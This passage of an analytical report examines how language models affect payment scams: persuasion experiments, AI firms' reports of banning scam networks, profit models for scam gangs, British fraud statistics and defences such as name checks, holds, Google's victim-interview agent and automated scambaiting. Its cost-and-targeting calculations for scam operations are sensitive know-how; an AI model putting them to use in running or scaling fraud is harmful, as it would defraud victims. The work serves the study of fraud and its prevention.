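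The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a chat on a neutral topic, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7p.

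The AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

The limited version is more relevant to scams, because a scammer posing as a lover or a used-car seller can't send 300 words in a second without exposing the deception. The romance trial's software slowed the AI down for this reason. An AI that only matched coached debaters would still be much more persuasive than most scam workers, since the coached debaters moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary people did.

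The study's most worrying findings for fraud are that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people who had heard more of them were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. But these were mostly wrong details in arguments for real policies. Someone who doesn't question an incorrect statistic about housing may still check a claim that their bank account is in danger.

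There are other reasons not to apply the results directly to scams:

- The charity was real and the most anyone could give was £1, which the researchers had just handed them.
- The participants had signed up to talk to a stranger, whereas a scammer has to get a reply first.
- The human persuaders had to type every message, while workers in scam compounds paste in prepared text. The AI's lead over a compound would therefore probably be smaller.
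- Everything happened in writing, so the study offers no evidence about fake-police calls.

The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again months later, and the AI's effect on a new donation was undetectable. This fading offers little protection against scams that use instant payments, since the victim only has to believe the story until the transfer goes through.

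### AI in working scam operations

AI companies have published most of the documented cases, because they can see what customers type. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) described banning accounts that had used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and replies to victims. The accounts were linked to networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that the groups it banned had fitted AI into their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it, which matches what the 34 insiders described.

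More recent cases involve some automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some requests into ChatGPT themselves and left other conversations to a chatbot. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported a romance-scam bot and services for creating false identities among the misuse it found (Anthropic, 2025). Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users.

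Some gangs use one AI account for several scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI found the group after a lead from WhatsApp, whose investigators could see parts of the operation that OpenAI could not.

Such leads matter because the text of a romance scam can look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance chats, covering only first contact and trust-building, through three commercial filters. The filters flagged some of the chats, but every flag was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment. One of these filters caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands. AI companies are therefore likely to find crude scams more often than those that build trust slowly.

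These reports can't show how common AI is in scams. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse. Companies also have more reason to publish the operations they stopped than the ones they missed.

Police and journalists have also found AI in use in real scams. Reuters reporters who worked with Heiding and Lermen documented gangs in South-East Asia that abducted people and forced them to use language models on victims. In the police cases from Taiwan and Hong Kong, scammers used AI to fake faces in video calls, where they posed as mainland officers, and in banks' selfie checks. A fake face is easier to prove than AI-written text, because investigators can compare it with the person who was in front of the camera.

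Even specialists often can't tell from outside an operation whether it used AI. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 fact checks of suspected AI content published by the British charity Full Fact, mostly about politics but including some scams. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. They had the video or picture and time to study it, while a fraud victim may have only a few text messages and a bank may have only the payment.

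Scammers who run a model on their own computer are even harder to find. To imitate an attacker who wants to stay hidden, Czybik and colleagues generated emails this way, using models that anyone can download. No AI company could have seen the emails being written or closed an account to stop them.

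## How AI changes a scammer's costs and profits

Language models can hold a scammer's conversations for a cent or two each. That lowers a gang's costs, but it raises the gang's income only if talking to people was what held it back. A simple formula keeps the two effects apart:

Profit = people contacted × share who pay × average loss × share kept − contact costs − labour costs

A gang keeps the share of the stolen money that remains after banks block or recover some of it and mules take a cut. It also can't collect more than its mule accounts can pass on before banks close them.

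### A thousand conversations

A hypothetical gang sells goods that don't exist. It holds 1,000 conversations of 15 minutes each, pays its operators £4 an hour and keeps half of what victims send. Its victims lose £671 each, the average for a British purchase scam in 2025, according to UK Finance.

The operators cost £1,000. If 1% of 1,000 people pay, ten victims send a total of £6,710. The gang keeps half of that, £3,355, and makes a profit of £2,355. If only 0.2% pay, the gang keeps £671 from two victims and loses about £330.

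If AI replaces the operators at a penny per conversation, the bill falls from £1,000 to £10 and both campaigns make money. A penny is a reasonable guess, because running both the buyer and the seller in Squire's furniture experiment cost about 1.5 cents per conversation.

| Profit from 1,000 conversations | 1% pay | 0.2% pay |
|---|---|---|
| Operators at £4 an hour | £2,355 | −£329 |
| Operators at £1 an hour | £3,105 | £421 |
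| AI at 1p a conversation | £3,345 | £661 |
| AI, plus £1 of advertising per conversation | £2,345 | −£339 |

With human operators at £4 an hour, the gang breaks even when one person in 336 pays. With AI, it needs only one in about 33,600.

Of these numbers, only the £671 was measured. The penny figure leaves out the cost of the people who set up the software and the fake profiles. The results also depend heavily on the £4 wage, since a gang that uses forced labour pays far less. At £1 an hour, even the poor campaign is profitable with human operators, and AI adds only £240 to its profit. This fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that forced workers were cheaper than AI.

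The last row of the table adds the cost of reaching people, since someone has to answer an advert or a message before a conversation starts. If each reply costs £1 in advertising, the poor campaign loses money again, however little the conversations cost. A gang that automates its conversations will therefore care much more about the price of adverts and how quickly platforms remove them.

### The ceiling set by mule accounts

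The gang could buy 100,000 AI conversations with the £1,000 it used to spend on operators. If 0.2% of those people paid, 200 victims would lose £134,200 and the gang would clear about £66,000. This assumes that the gang has accounts to receive the money.

If a mule account takes five payments, or £3,355, before a victim complains and the bank closes it, the gang would need 40 accounts to collect from 200 victims. With only two, it could collect from ten, no matter how many people it talks to.

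| Gang with two mule accounts | Conversations needed | Profit with operators | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% pay | 1,000 | £2,355 | £3,345 |
| 0.2% pay | 5,000 | −£1,645 | £3,305 |

Victims lose £6,710 in all four cases. If the gang was already filling its accounts, AI raises its profit by 42% but doesn't change victims' losses. If the gang had spare accounts because it couldn't find enough willing victims, AI lets it use them, and losses rise until the accounts run out. Florêncio and Herley described the same bottleneck for stolen passwords.

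The ceiling can move, though. When 1% pay, AI saves the gang £99 per victim, about 15% of the £671. The gang could use that saving to raise mules' commission from 10% to nearly 25% and still make as much as before. More people would presumably rent out their accounts at that price. If many gangs had cheap AI but few had accounts, the people who recruit mules would probably get much of the saving.

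### Why scammers used to drive sceptics away

Many scam emails are obviously silly, and some say they come from Nigeria, a country that readers associate with scams. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* argued that this helps the scammer. The emails cost almost nothing to send, but dealing with the people who reply is expensive. *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, explains that some of these people later realise it is a scam and drop out, which wastes the scammer's time. A ridiculous story puts them off at the start, so the people who do reply are more likely to pay.

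An invented example shows how this works, using the same £1 per human conversation and half of £671 kept per victim:

| | Plausible message | Ridiculous message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 4 | 3 |
| Profit with operators | £342 | £907 |
| Profit with AI | £1,332 | £1,006 |

A gang with human operators earns more from the ridiculous message, even though it loses one of the four victims. AI makes the plausible message more profitable, because the gang can afford to talk to the 996 people who won't pay.

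Herley treats the scammer's choice of targets as a classification problem, like a medical test that has to find a few sick people among many healthy ones. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay, *G* the scammer's gain from each of them and *C* the cost of a wasted conversation. A filter, such as a silly story, lets through a share *t* of the people who would pay and a share *f* of those who wouldn't. Talking to everyone it lets through is profitable when

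*t* / *f* > (1 − *d*) / *d* × *C* / *G*

Suppose only 0.02% of people would pay. With human operators, the gang profits only if its filter lets payers through at more than about 15 times the rate of everyone else. With AI, that ratio needs to exceed just 0.15 or so. Without a filter the ratio is 1, so the gang can talk to everybody and still profit.

Before cheap AI, the cost of failed conversations protected many people. When a group contains a smaller share of potential victims, scammers have to filter more strictly, which also excludes most of the people who would have paid. Herley calculates that when victims become 10 times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall by a factor of 1,000. Scammers also need an accurate filter to find victims, but they need many victims to build one. A gang that can afford a million failed conversations can use them to learn who pays.

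By making conversation cheap, AI should lead scammers to use more believable pretexts and talk longer with doubtful people. It should also lead them to target groups that used to be too poor or too wary to be worth the effort. Expecting a scam to look absurd will become a less useful rule of thumb.

But sceptics still cost a gang money because they can report it. If one sceptic in 1,000 gets an unused mule account closed, the gang loses about £1,680 of future income, or £1.68 per conversation with a sceptic, which is more than the operator cost. Gangs can reduce the risk by giving out the account number only at the end, but they still have some reason to avoid people who are likely to complain.

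### Which scams gain most

Scammers can pay for more hours of talking in some types of scam than in others. The table uses UK Finance's figures for 2025. The last column divides the money scammers keep (again half) by £4 an hour to give the hours of talking it would pay for, including time spent on people who never pay.

| Type of scam | Average loss per case | Payments per case | Operator hours a gang could afford per victim |
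|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | £671 | 1.5 | 84 |
| Advance fee | £2,400 | 3.5 | 300 |
| Romance | £6,200 | 9.7 | 770 |
| Posing as police or bank staff | £9,200 | 3.2 | 1,150 |
| Investment | £14,900 | 3.8 | 1,860 |
| Posing as a chief executive | £28,400 | 1.3 | 3,550 |

Each case is one account, so someone who paid from two banks counts twice. Individual cases also vary widely around the averages.

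Purchase scams have the thinnest margin, but cheaper conversation may not help them most, because a buyer who has found a bargain needs little persuading. Buyers also soon complain when nothing arrives. Gangs that run these scams are therefore likely to run short of adverts and accounts before they run short of capacity to talk to buyers.

Romance scammers probably have the most to gain from AI. An operator who spends 20 minutes a day on one target for a month works ten hours, which costs £40. If the gang keeps half of £6,200, one target in about 77 must pay for it to break even. If AI could do the same month of messaging for £1, one in 3,100 would be enough. Accounts also limit these scams less, because victims who believe they are in a relationship don't complain for a long time. They pay in instalments averaging about £640, which look ordinary to a bank.

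Investment scams have similar advantages and a higher average loss, £14,900, so scammers could already afford plenty of human labour. Much of the work goes into adverts and a convincing fake trading site. AI can help produce both, but the saving is small compared with the average loss.

A fake police or bank call happens live and may last for hours. The experiments on romance and marketplace scams used text, so they provide little evidence on whether AI could keep a frightened person on the phone. The average loss per victim would also pay for more than a thousand operator hours, so wages are unlikely to limit a gang.

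Wages matter least in CEO fraud, where a criminal poses as a company's boss and asks an employee for an urgent payment. Britain had only 197 cases in 2025. The difficult part is learning how the company pays its bills and, often, getting into its email. AI could still raise the share of employees who pay by imitating the boss's voice or writing style.

### The case that AI is already driving growth

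Much of the industry attributes the recent rise in fraud to AI. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin argue that AI lowers barriers, raises success rates and lets criminals grow quickly. Which? (2026) blames "AI-driven scams" for the rise in transfers within the same bank and abroad. UK Finance had predicted that AI-generated fraud would become the fastest-growing risk, and one specialist told IT Brief UK, a technology news site, that this was coming true.

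None of these sources gives a count. UK Finance sorts APP fraud into eight types, none of them based on AI use, so its figures can't confirm the prediction. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin sell fraud detection. The growth that Which? points to has a simpler explanation, since Britain's refund rule doesn't cover payments by those two routes.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scam operations with links to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked operations handled 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. It attributes the difference to AI removing a gang's need for a trained person in every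 conversation.

The comparison has a serious selection problem. Chainalysis started with known scammers and looked for those who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade paper. Large, rich gangs are more likely to buy specialist tools, and would take more money even if the tools didn't help. The comparison could also understate AI's effect, because a gang whose staff use an ordinary chatbot account makes no such payment and is counted as not using AI.

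The figures also don't quite support the claim that AI-linked gangs persuade a larger share of people. These gangs handled nine times as many transfers but took only 4.5 times as much money, so unless they ran for a much shorter time, each transfer brought in about half as much. Cheaper conversation would produce that pattern by making it worthwhile to scam people out of smaller sums, but so would any large operation that runs many small scams.

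The average loss across all crypto scams, however, rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis took this as a sign of better targeting. If gangs had mainly used AI to reach more people, the average should have fallen.

A better study would compare the change in each gang's income after it first bought AI tools with the change over the same period for similar gangs that never bought them. Chainalysis probably has the data for this.

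### The case for cash-out, advertising and ordinary labour

The rival view is that scams grew because criminals got better at moving money, buying adverts and recruiting workers. Chainalysis has evidence for this too. It estimates that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025 and grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*, 2026). In testimony to the US Senate, the company argued for cutting scam networks off from the financial system (Burns Koven, 2026).

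These networks launder the proceeds of every kind of crime, so their growth is only loosely tied to scams. AI could also have caused that growth, if it helped gangs steal more and so need more laundering. But access to professional launderers raises the amount a gang can earn, whether or not it uses AI.

In Britain, UK Finance attributes the rise in investment scams to fraudulent adverts and social media posts that promise large returns. It links the rise in advance fee scams to deposits for cars and holiday rentals that don't exist. Criminals can make such adverts with AI, but they were making them without it long before.

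In Open Banking (2026), a report on British payments made through third-party apps, payment firms say fraud is becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally. The average loss per case through these apps fell to £676 in early 2026, while cases became more frequent. We would expect this pattern if AI made it less expensive for scammers to talk to victims, but the firms' feedback is anecdotal and the fall covers a single quarter.

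Some of the growth in fraud has no obvious link to AI. BioCatch counted 140% more phishing attempts at its British clients in 2025, and AI may well have helped write those messages. But it also counted 112% more fraud with stolen devices, which usually starts with someone taking a phone.

### Testing both views on Britain in 2025

Some types of scam rose in Britain in 2025 while others fell, which allows a limited test of the two explanations. The case numbers below are from UK Finance.

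| Type of scam | Cases in 2021 | Cases in 2023 | Cases in 2024 | Cases in 2025 | Change in losses, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 3,270 | 4,160 | 5,210 | 6,335 | +23% |
| Investment | 12,074 | 10,226 | 11,809 | 14,893 | +40% |
| Posing as police or bank staff | 29,406 | 10,594 | 7,789 | 6,016 | −18% |
| Posing as a chief executive | 461 | 411 | 277 | 197 | −53% |

The rises fit the AI explanation quite well, because romance and investment scams depend on weeks of messages, which AI makes cheaper to produce. Romance scams also show the pattern of more victims and smaller losses. Between 2023 and 2025, cases rose by 52% while the average loss fell from about £8,800 to £6,200.

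That pattern has other explanations, though. Banks may have stopped victims before they sent as much. People may also have started to report smaller losses after October 2024, when refunds became compulsory. Romance cases were already rising in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely available.

The falls are harder to explain if AI is the main force. Cloned voices and fake video should help people who pose as a bank, the police or a boss, yet those scams shrank. Invoice scams, which rely on well-written emails, also fell slightly. But wages were never the main obstacle in CEO fraud, so cheaper conversation would not have increased it much. The 53% fall also amounts to only £6.3 million in losses, which a few large thefts could reverse.

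Whether a type of scam is rising or falling matches whether banks can stop it. The types that shrank all divert a payment from its intended destination, which name checks and warnings can catch. UK Finance credits consumer campaigns and payment warnings for the fall in fake police and bank calls. It has an interest in praising its members, but the fall began after 2021 and has continued since, which is consistent with controls gradually improving.

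Better controls also hide any effect AI has on fraud. Losses in Britain would fall by 18% if criminals made 50% more calls but their success rate dropped by 45%. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes other changes in these years, including the publication of firms' fraud data from October 2023 and compulsory refunds a year later. Changes in losses are therefore poor evidence of whether criminals are using AI.

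Reporting delays make it even harder to measure AI's effect on romance and investment scams, the types it should help most. Victims can take years to realise they have been scammed, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 must come from scams that began in 2023 or earlier, when fewer gangs used AI. Many people who started talking to an AI-assisted scammer in 2025 are also not in the figures yet.

Business Quarter reports that advance fee cases more than doubled in the first half of 2026 while losses rose by 73%, so the average loss per case fell by at least an eighth. Of all the British figures, these look most like those of a scam that has become cheaper to run.

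APP losses were £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% higher than a year earlier. The reported figures imply losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025 and £317 million in the second, so fraud jumped in mid-2025 and then stayed roughly flat. A steady spread of AI should produce a steadier climb. This is only weak evidence against AI as the main cause, because the industry revises its figures. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) put all payment fraud for the first half of 2025 at £629.3 million, while the 8% rise reported in 2026 implies a base of about £611 million.

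AI probably explains some of the growth in romance and advance fee scams, and less of the growth in investment scams, much of which is due to adverts and slow reporting. AI's share of total British losses is unknown and can't be calculated from the published data. Comparing losses across languages would be a better test of its effect. Gangs have long been able to find people who write English, but few scam workers write Finnish or Hungarian. If AI is removing that shortage, losses to text-based scams should have risen faster since 2023 in Finland and Hungary than in Britain.

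## The cases compared: what spread, what stayed local and which defences scale

Scammers on the four payment systems tell many of the same stories. The systems differ more in which features scammers can abuse, how they get the money out and who bears the loss.

| | Faster Payments | Pix | UPI | M-Pesa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scam: who the caller claims to be | Bank fraud team or police | Bank call centre | Customer care, telecom regulator or police | Safaricom customer care |
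| Scam tied to a feature of the system | None of note | False complaints to MED | Collect requests, until October 2025 | Forged text receipts, false requests for a reversal |
| Usual cash-out | Mule accounts, then cryptocurrency or a transfer abroad | Mule accounts, then cash, goods or cryptocurrency | Mule accounts, then cryptocurrency | Cash from an agent |
| Who usually bears an APP loss | The two banks, half each | The victim, less what MED recovers | The victim | The victim |
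| Main control | Refund rule and name check | Fraud flags, limits and tracing | Payment limits and mule detection | Automatic checks on SIM replacements |

The scams that all four countries share need nothing from the payment system except a way to send money. A call from a fake bank works wherever people have an account and fear losing their money, and a gang can usually adapt it to a new country by changing which institution the caller claims to represent. Taiwanese gangs took the fake-police call to South Korea and probably helped bring it to India. The simpler scams could easily have started separately in each country.

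Scams that abuse a payment feature stay where the feature is, but criminals find similar tricks wherever a similar feature exists. Pix in Brazil and M-Pesa in Kenya both let payers ask for money back, and in both countries criminals use this to reclaim money that the recipient has already returned. There is no known link between the two versions, so criminals probably invented the trick twice. Any country that lets payers reverse an instant payment should expect to see it.

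A payment operator can end a local scam by removing the feature it depends on, as NPCI did with collect requests. It can't do this for scams shared across systems, because they depend on the payment itself.

### Two tests

AI makes it cheaper for scammers to contact people and may make their stories more convincing. A good defence therefore has to stay affordable when scammers make ten times as many attempts (the cost test) and still work when the victim trusts the scammer and wants the payment to go through (the belief test).

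The check that shows Kenyan banks when a customer's SIM last changed passes both tests, because software runs it and nobody has to change the victim's mind. But it only stops SIM-swap fraud, and APP fraud is harder to defend against.

| Defence | Does the cost stay flat? | Does it work when the victim believes the lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Name check | Yes | Only if the scammer gave a name that doesn't match |
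| On-screen warning | Yes | Rarely |
| Automatic delay | Yes | Only if doubts arise before it ends |
| Hold with a staff investigation | No | Sometimes |
| Filter that reads messages | Yes | Yes, if it recognises the scam |
| Registration of text senders and advertisers | Mostly | Yes, on the routes it covers |
| AI interviews with victims | Mostly | No, but they can protect later victims |
| Automated conversations with scammers | Not while staff approve each message | Yes |
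| Liability for receiving banks | Mostly | Yes |
| Mule detection | Mostly | Yes |
| Tracing money through several accounts | Partly | Only after the victim complains |

### Name checks

A name check costs very little, and the number of checks depends on how many payments people make, not how many calls scammers make. However, name checks are weak on the belief test.

In 2019 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) ordered the six biggest banking groups to introduce Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer types with the name on the account. It now covers around 99% of Faster Payments transactions. The PSR's 2022 consultation paper, *Confirmation of Payee*, reported "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of some types of APP fraud and that firms using it received less stolen money. The PSR's press release *PSR finalises plans for the wider implementation of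 fraud prevention tool* went further than that evidence, crediting the check with slowing APP scams in general. Gangs may also have moved their accounts to firms that didn't have the check yet, though this is less of a concern now that nearly every firm has it.

Later figures fit the narrower claim. According to UK Finance, scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient made up more than half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. The amount lost to them also fell, from over £210 million to £139 million, so the growth of other scams doesn't fully explain their smaller share. Losses to scams in which victims pay the person they meant to pay rose by 35% in 2025 alone, to £437 million. Banks improved their warnings and monitoring over the same years, so the name check can't be the only cause of the fall.

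The EU has required a similar check since 9 October 2025. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank to check the name, and the reply is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". After a close match, the payer sees the payee's real name (Banco de España, *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, 2025). More than 2,700 payment firms joined the scheme within six months (European Payments Council, *2025*, 2026).

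There seems to be no published estimate yet of how much fraud the EU check has prevented. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, comes closest in *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026), which reports 57.4 million checks in five months and a survey in which 68% of people had noticed the check. Half of those said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. That is encouraging, but some of those transfers may have been typing mistakes rather than fraud.

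The check may catch less fraud than people hope, because many honest payments fail it too. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*, a note from a French bank, cites French figures from the first month, when 80% of 180 million transactions produced a full or partial match and about 36 million didn't. If scams were as common among these payments as they are on Faster Payments, at 90 per million, there were about 16,000 of them. Even if every scam had failed the check, more than 2,000 honest payments would have failed it for each one. A payer who ignores a mismatch is therefore nearly always right, and people will learn this quickly. The ratio should improve as firms correct the names they hold and payers learn to type the registered name.

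Natixis CIB also found that the check had little effect on the number of transfers. It evidently didn't scare off honest users, but the finding also means that few people abandoned a payment because of a mismatch.

M-Pesa and Pix display the recipient's name instead of comparing it with one the payer typed. This avoids false mismatches but relies on the payer to notice a wrong name. It probably helps most with mistyped numbers. It also lets anyone who enters a phone number learn who owns it, which a scammer can use to start a conversation.

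A scammer can get around either design by telling the victim the mule's real name and passing the mule off as, say, "our payments officer". In Britain the victim then types that name and gets a match, which makes the payment look safer than it would without the check.

### Warnings

On-screen warnings are about as cheap as name checks, and many British firms have made theirs more specific. Around 15 told Frontier Economics they had changed their warnings since 2023, and some were testing different versions for different types of scam. But firms reported that customers ignore warnings, especially in romance and investment scams, where the scammer has had weeks to earn their trust.

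Most controlled trials have tested whether people recognise a scam, not whether they stop paying. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, gave 78 people eight chat conversations, four of them scams. Some participants also saw a score for how likely the chat was to be a scam and an AI prediction of what a scammer would write next. If the other person's next message closely matched the prediction, that suggested a scam.

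People judged 90% of the conversations correctly without the hints and 95% with them. The share of scams they missed fell from 12% to 3%. Nearly all of the benefit came from a fake job offer, which only 64% of people recognised without help. Hints raised that share by 23 to 31 percentage points. People spotted the fake officials, lovers and investments almost every time even without hints. Real victims lose large sums to all three, so that result reflects the test more than how easy those scams are to spot.

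The hints were also better than any real product's would be, because the researchers wrote the "predictions" by paraphrasing the scammer's actual next message and set the scores knowing which chats were scams. The result is therefore close to the most that such hints could achieve with these conversations. Participants under 25 were worst at spotting the fake job and also found the hints for it less helpful, so an app that people choose to install might not reach those who need it most.

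*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings more realistically, on blind and sighted people who received simulated scam calls in everyday settings. The simulated scam went no further than a recording asking the person to press one. People who hang up on a recording might still obey someone convincingly posing as a detective two hours into a call.

A bank could test warnings much better by randomly assigning them to risky payments and counting how many customers go on to lose money. It could also follow up later, as *ShieldUp!* (2025) did. That trial assigned 3,000 people in India to a scam-training game, awareness videos or an unrelated game, then tested them again 21 days later. The follow-up matters because customers may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, even if it worked at first.

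The most promising result comes from a British bank whose app shows customers whether the bank is really calling them, instead of giving them advice. The bank introduced this in 2024 along with new detection rules, and told Frontier that reports of scams impersonating it had since fallen by more than 70%. Across all of UK Finance's members, cases of people posing as police or bank staff fell by 23% in 2025, so the bank probably did better than most, though the two figures cover different periods. The indicator costs the same however many fake calls gangs make. It fails if the customer never opens the app or if the caller claims to be from the police, and some scammers may have switched to doing that.

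Warnings mostly irritate honest users, but the irritation can add up. One company told Frontier that some payments through third-party apps involve six to 16 screens. It also said that the share of customers completing such payments fell by about ten percentage points after one bank added a card reader check for first payments to a shop.

### Delays and holds

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have had up to 72 hours longer to hold an outgoing payment when they have good reason to suspect fraud. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to investigate or to talk to the customer. Bank staff call this conversation "breaking the spell". They told Frontier that it can take several calls, some lasting hours, and some customers still insist on paying.

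This kind of hold fails the cost test. One British firm roughly tripled the weekly number of alerts for its investigators (up 207%), and the value of fraud it prevented also roughly tripled (up 193%). That was worth doing, but if AI doubled the number of attempts, the firm would need to double its work just to stop the same share. A fraud technology company told Frontier, "There are only so many payments you can stop." A large bank now detects 53% of scam payments by value before they go through, up from about 37% in 2021, but it spent £3.6 million on fraud staff and also bought better software.

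British bank staff can call the police when a customer in a branch seems to be paying a scammer, but this defence is also hard to scale. According to UK Finance, staff made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, which prevented losses of £58.8 million, or almost £4,900 per call. The calls protect some victims whom no on-screen warning would convince. But each one takes an alert cashier and a police officer, and most payments no longer go through a branch.

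An automatic delay needs no staff, but its value depends on whether victims change their minds while they wait. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the clearest trigger for paying in job scams, which suggests that a forced pause would help. However, the study relied on victims' own accounts. It recommends randomised trials of cooling-off periods, which would provide much better evidence.

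Singapore's delays mainly target thieves who have stolen a login. When a bank holds a payment because an account is emptying quickly, a customer deceived by a scammer can end the hold by confirming the payment. Only the police power to restrict an account works regardless of what the victim wants, and officers have to judge each case.

In Australia, banks agreed in 2023 to question or delay some payments, such as those to new recipients, and to limit payments to high-risk cryptocurrency platforms. Reported losses fell, but other measures from the same years could explain much of the drop, so it is unknown how much the delays contributed.

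Scammers can get around delays by telling victims to confirm the payment, as critics of India's proposed one-hour wait expected, or by splitting payments. Some British firms told Frontier that after they tightened controls on large payments, scammers asked for several smaller ones. The average British scam involved 1.7 payments over the period Frontier studied but 2.0 in July 2025, which fits that account, though it is only one month.

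Nobody knows how many honest payments banks hold, and the firms gave Frontier no comparable figures on holds or false alarms. Some customers were grateful for the intervention, and the ombudsman received few complaints about delays, but a delay can be serious if it stops a company from paying its staff on time. Frontier's summary report found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers and businesses, which would be more reassuring with data on the payments banks had wrongly stopped.

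### Blocking calls, texts and adverts

When a phone company or platform successfully blocks a scam message, the victim never sees it, so it doesn't matter how convincing the message is. Whether blocking keeps working as scams multiply depends on what the company or platform has to judge.

Message filters cost little to run, even on large numbers of messages. But AI can write every message differently and leave out the threats that filters look for. Commercial filters recognised none of the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues simulated, and a university's spam filter let through almost all the AI-written emails in Czybik and colleagues' study. Filters will probably keep catching crude scams but miss better-written ones.

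Rules about who may send a message avoid this problem because nobody has to judge the text. Scam texts fell sharply in Singapore after organisations had to register the names they send texts under. A scammer who uses AI to write a convincing bank message still can't register as the bank. The EU's future licence check on financial advertisers will work on the same principle.

Gangs get around registration by changing routes, much as Taiwan's gangs did when phone companies cut off the Kinmen signal. They can use messaging apps, hijacked accounts or phone numbers that belong to real people. Registration mainly burdens small organisations, which have to register before they can text their customers, and honest advertisers whose documents don't fit the platform's form.

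British data on where scams start are too incomplete to show whether phone companies are doing better. Scams that began on telephone networks accounted for 45% of APP losses in 2022 and 28% in 2025. But the share of losses that banks could not trace to any source rose from 4% to 24% over the same period, so the entire fall could be telephone losses that banks no longer trace. UK Finance says that lists of registered investment firms and government agencies are helping to reduce investment and impersonation scams, but it gives no figures, and investment losses rose by 40% that year.

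Phone companies can also help without blocking anything. In Britain, mobile networks send banks real-time signals that can show, for example, that a customer is on a call while making a payment. Scammers often coach victims to lie to their bank about what a payment is for, so a signal that doesn't depend on the victim's answer is more useful than another question on the screen. It also flags customers who are on ordinary calls, so a bank would have to combine it with other signs.

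### Google's agent that interviews victims

A payment company sees the payment but not the conversation that led to it, so Google built CASE, an AI agent that interviews people who report fraud in its payments app in India (Jaipuria, Gatto and colleagues, *CASE*, 2025). The agent asks how the scammer made contact, what they promised and how the user realised it was a scam. It must not promise a refund or give financial advice. A second AI system turns the conversation into structured data for human investigators and the software that looks for scammers.

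Users were often willing to talk to the AI, answering at least three follow-up questions in over 45% of conversations. In Google's evaluation of 3,000 live conversations, the AI matched human judgments about whether the user had been scammed 83.8% of the time, and about the type of scam 75.1% of the time. An error rate of about one in six in detecting scams is tolerable if the result is one signal among many, but much too high for closing an account automatically.

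Google projects that the new data will increase the share of scams it detects by 21%. The paper's summary presents this increase as already observed, but the results section explains that Google extrapolated it from a partial launch. The paper also doesn't give the starting rate, so the increase could be from 20% to 24% or from 60% to 73%. CASE worked only in English at the time, which excluded many UPI users.

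The agent comes close to passing the cost test, since interviewing every victim by phone would be far too expensive and another AI interview costs very little. The interview doesn't help the person interviewed, who has already paid, but it helps later victims if their scammer uses the same account or method. This makes CASE more useful against purchase scams, which people report within days, than against romance scams. Scammers could probably get around it by changing accounts sooner. They could also file false reports against honest sellers, as they already do with MED in Brazil, and any mistake would harm those sellers.

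### Automated conversations with scammers

Scambaiting means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or extract information. The most valuable information is the number of a mule account, which a bank can close before anyone pays into it. People have baited scammers by hand for years, but AI can do it on a much larger scale.

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studied a system that used ChatGPT to email 2,638 scammers over five months, writing as ten invented people. Just under half (48.7%) of the scammers replied, partly because about half of the silent addresses no longer worked. The scammers revealed account details or other sensitive information in about 32% of conversations. The typical exchange with a scammer who replied had nine messages and lasted more than four days.

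A person reviewed each of the system's messages before it went out, even during the four months when nobody edited them. In the remaining 34 days staff could edit the messages, and the share of scammers who replied hardly changed, from 47.8% to 51.0%. The staff accepted about 70% of the AI's suggestions. If the company could safely drop the review, its costs would barely rise with the number of scams. The study measured what scammers disclosed, not how many accounts banks closed or how much money victims kept.

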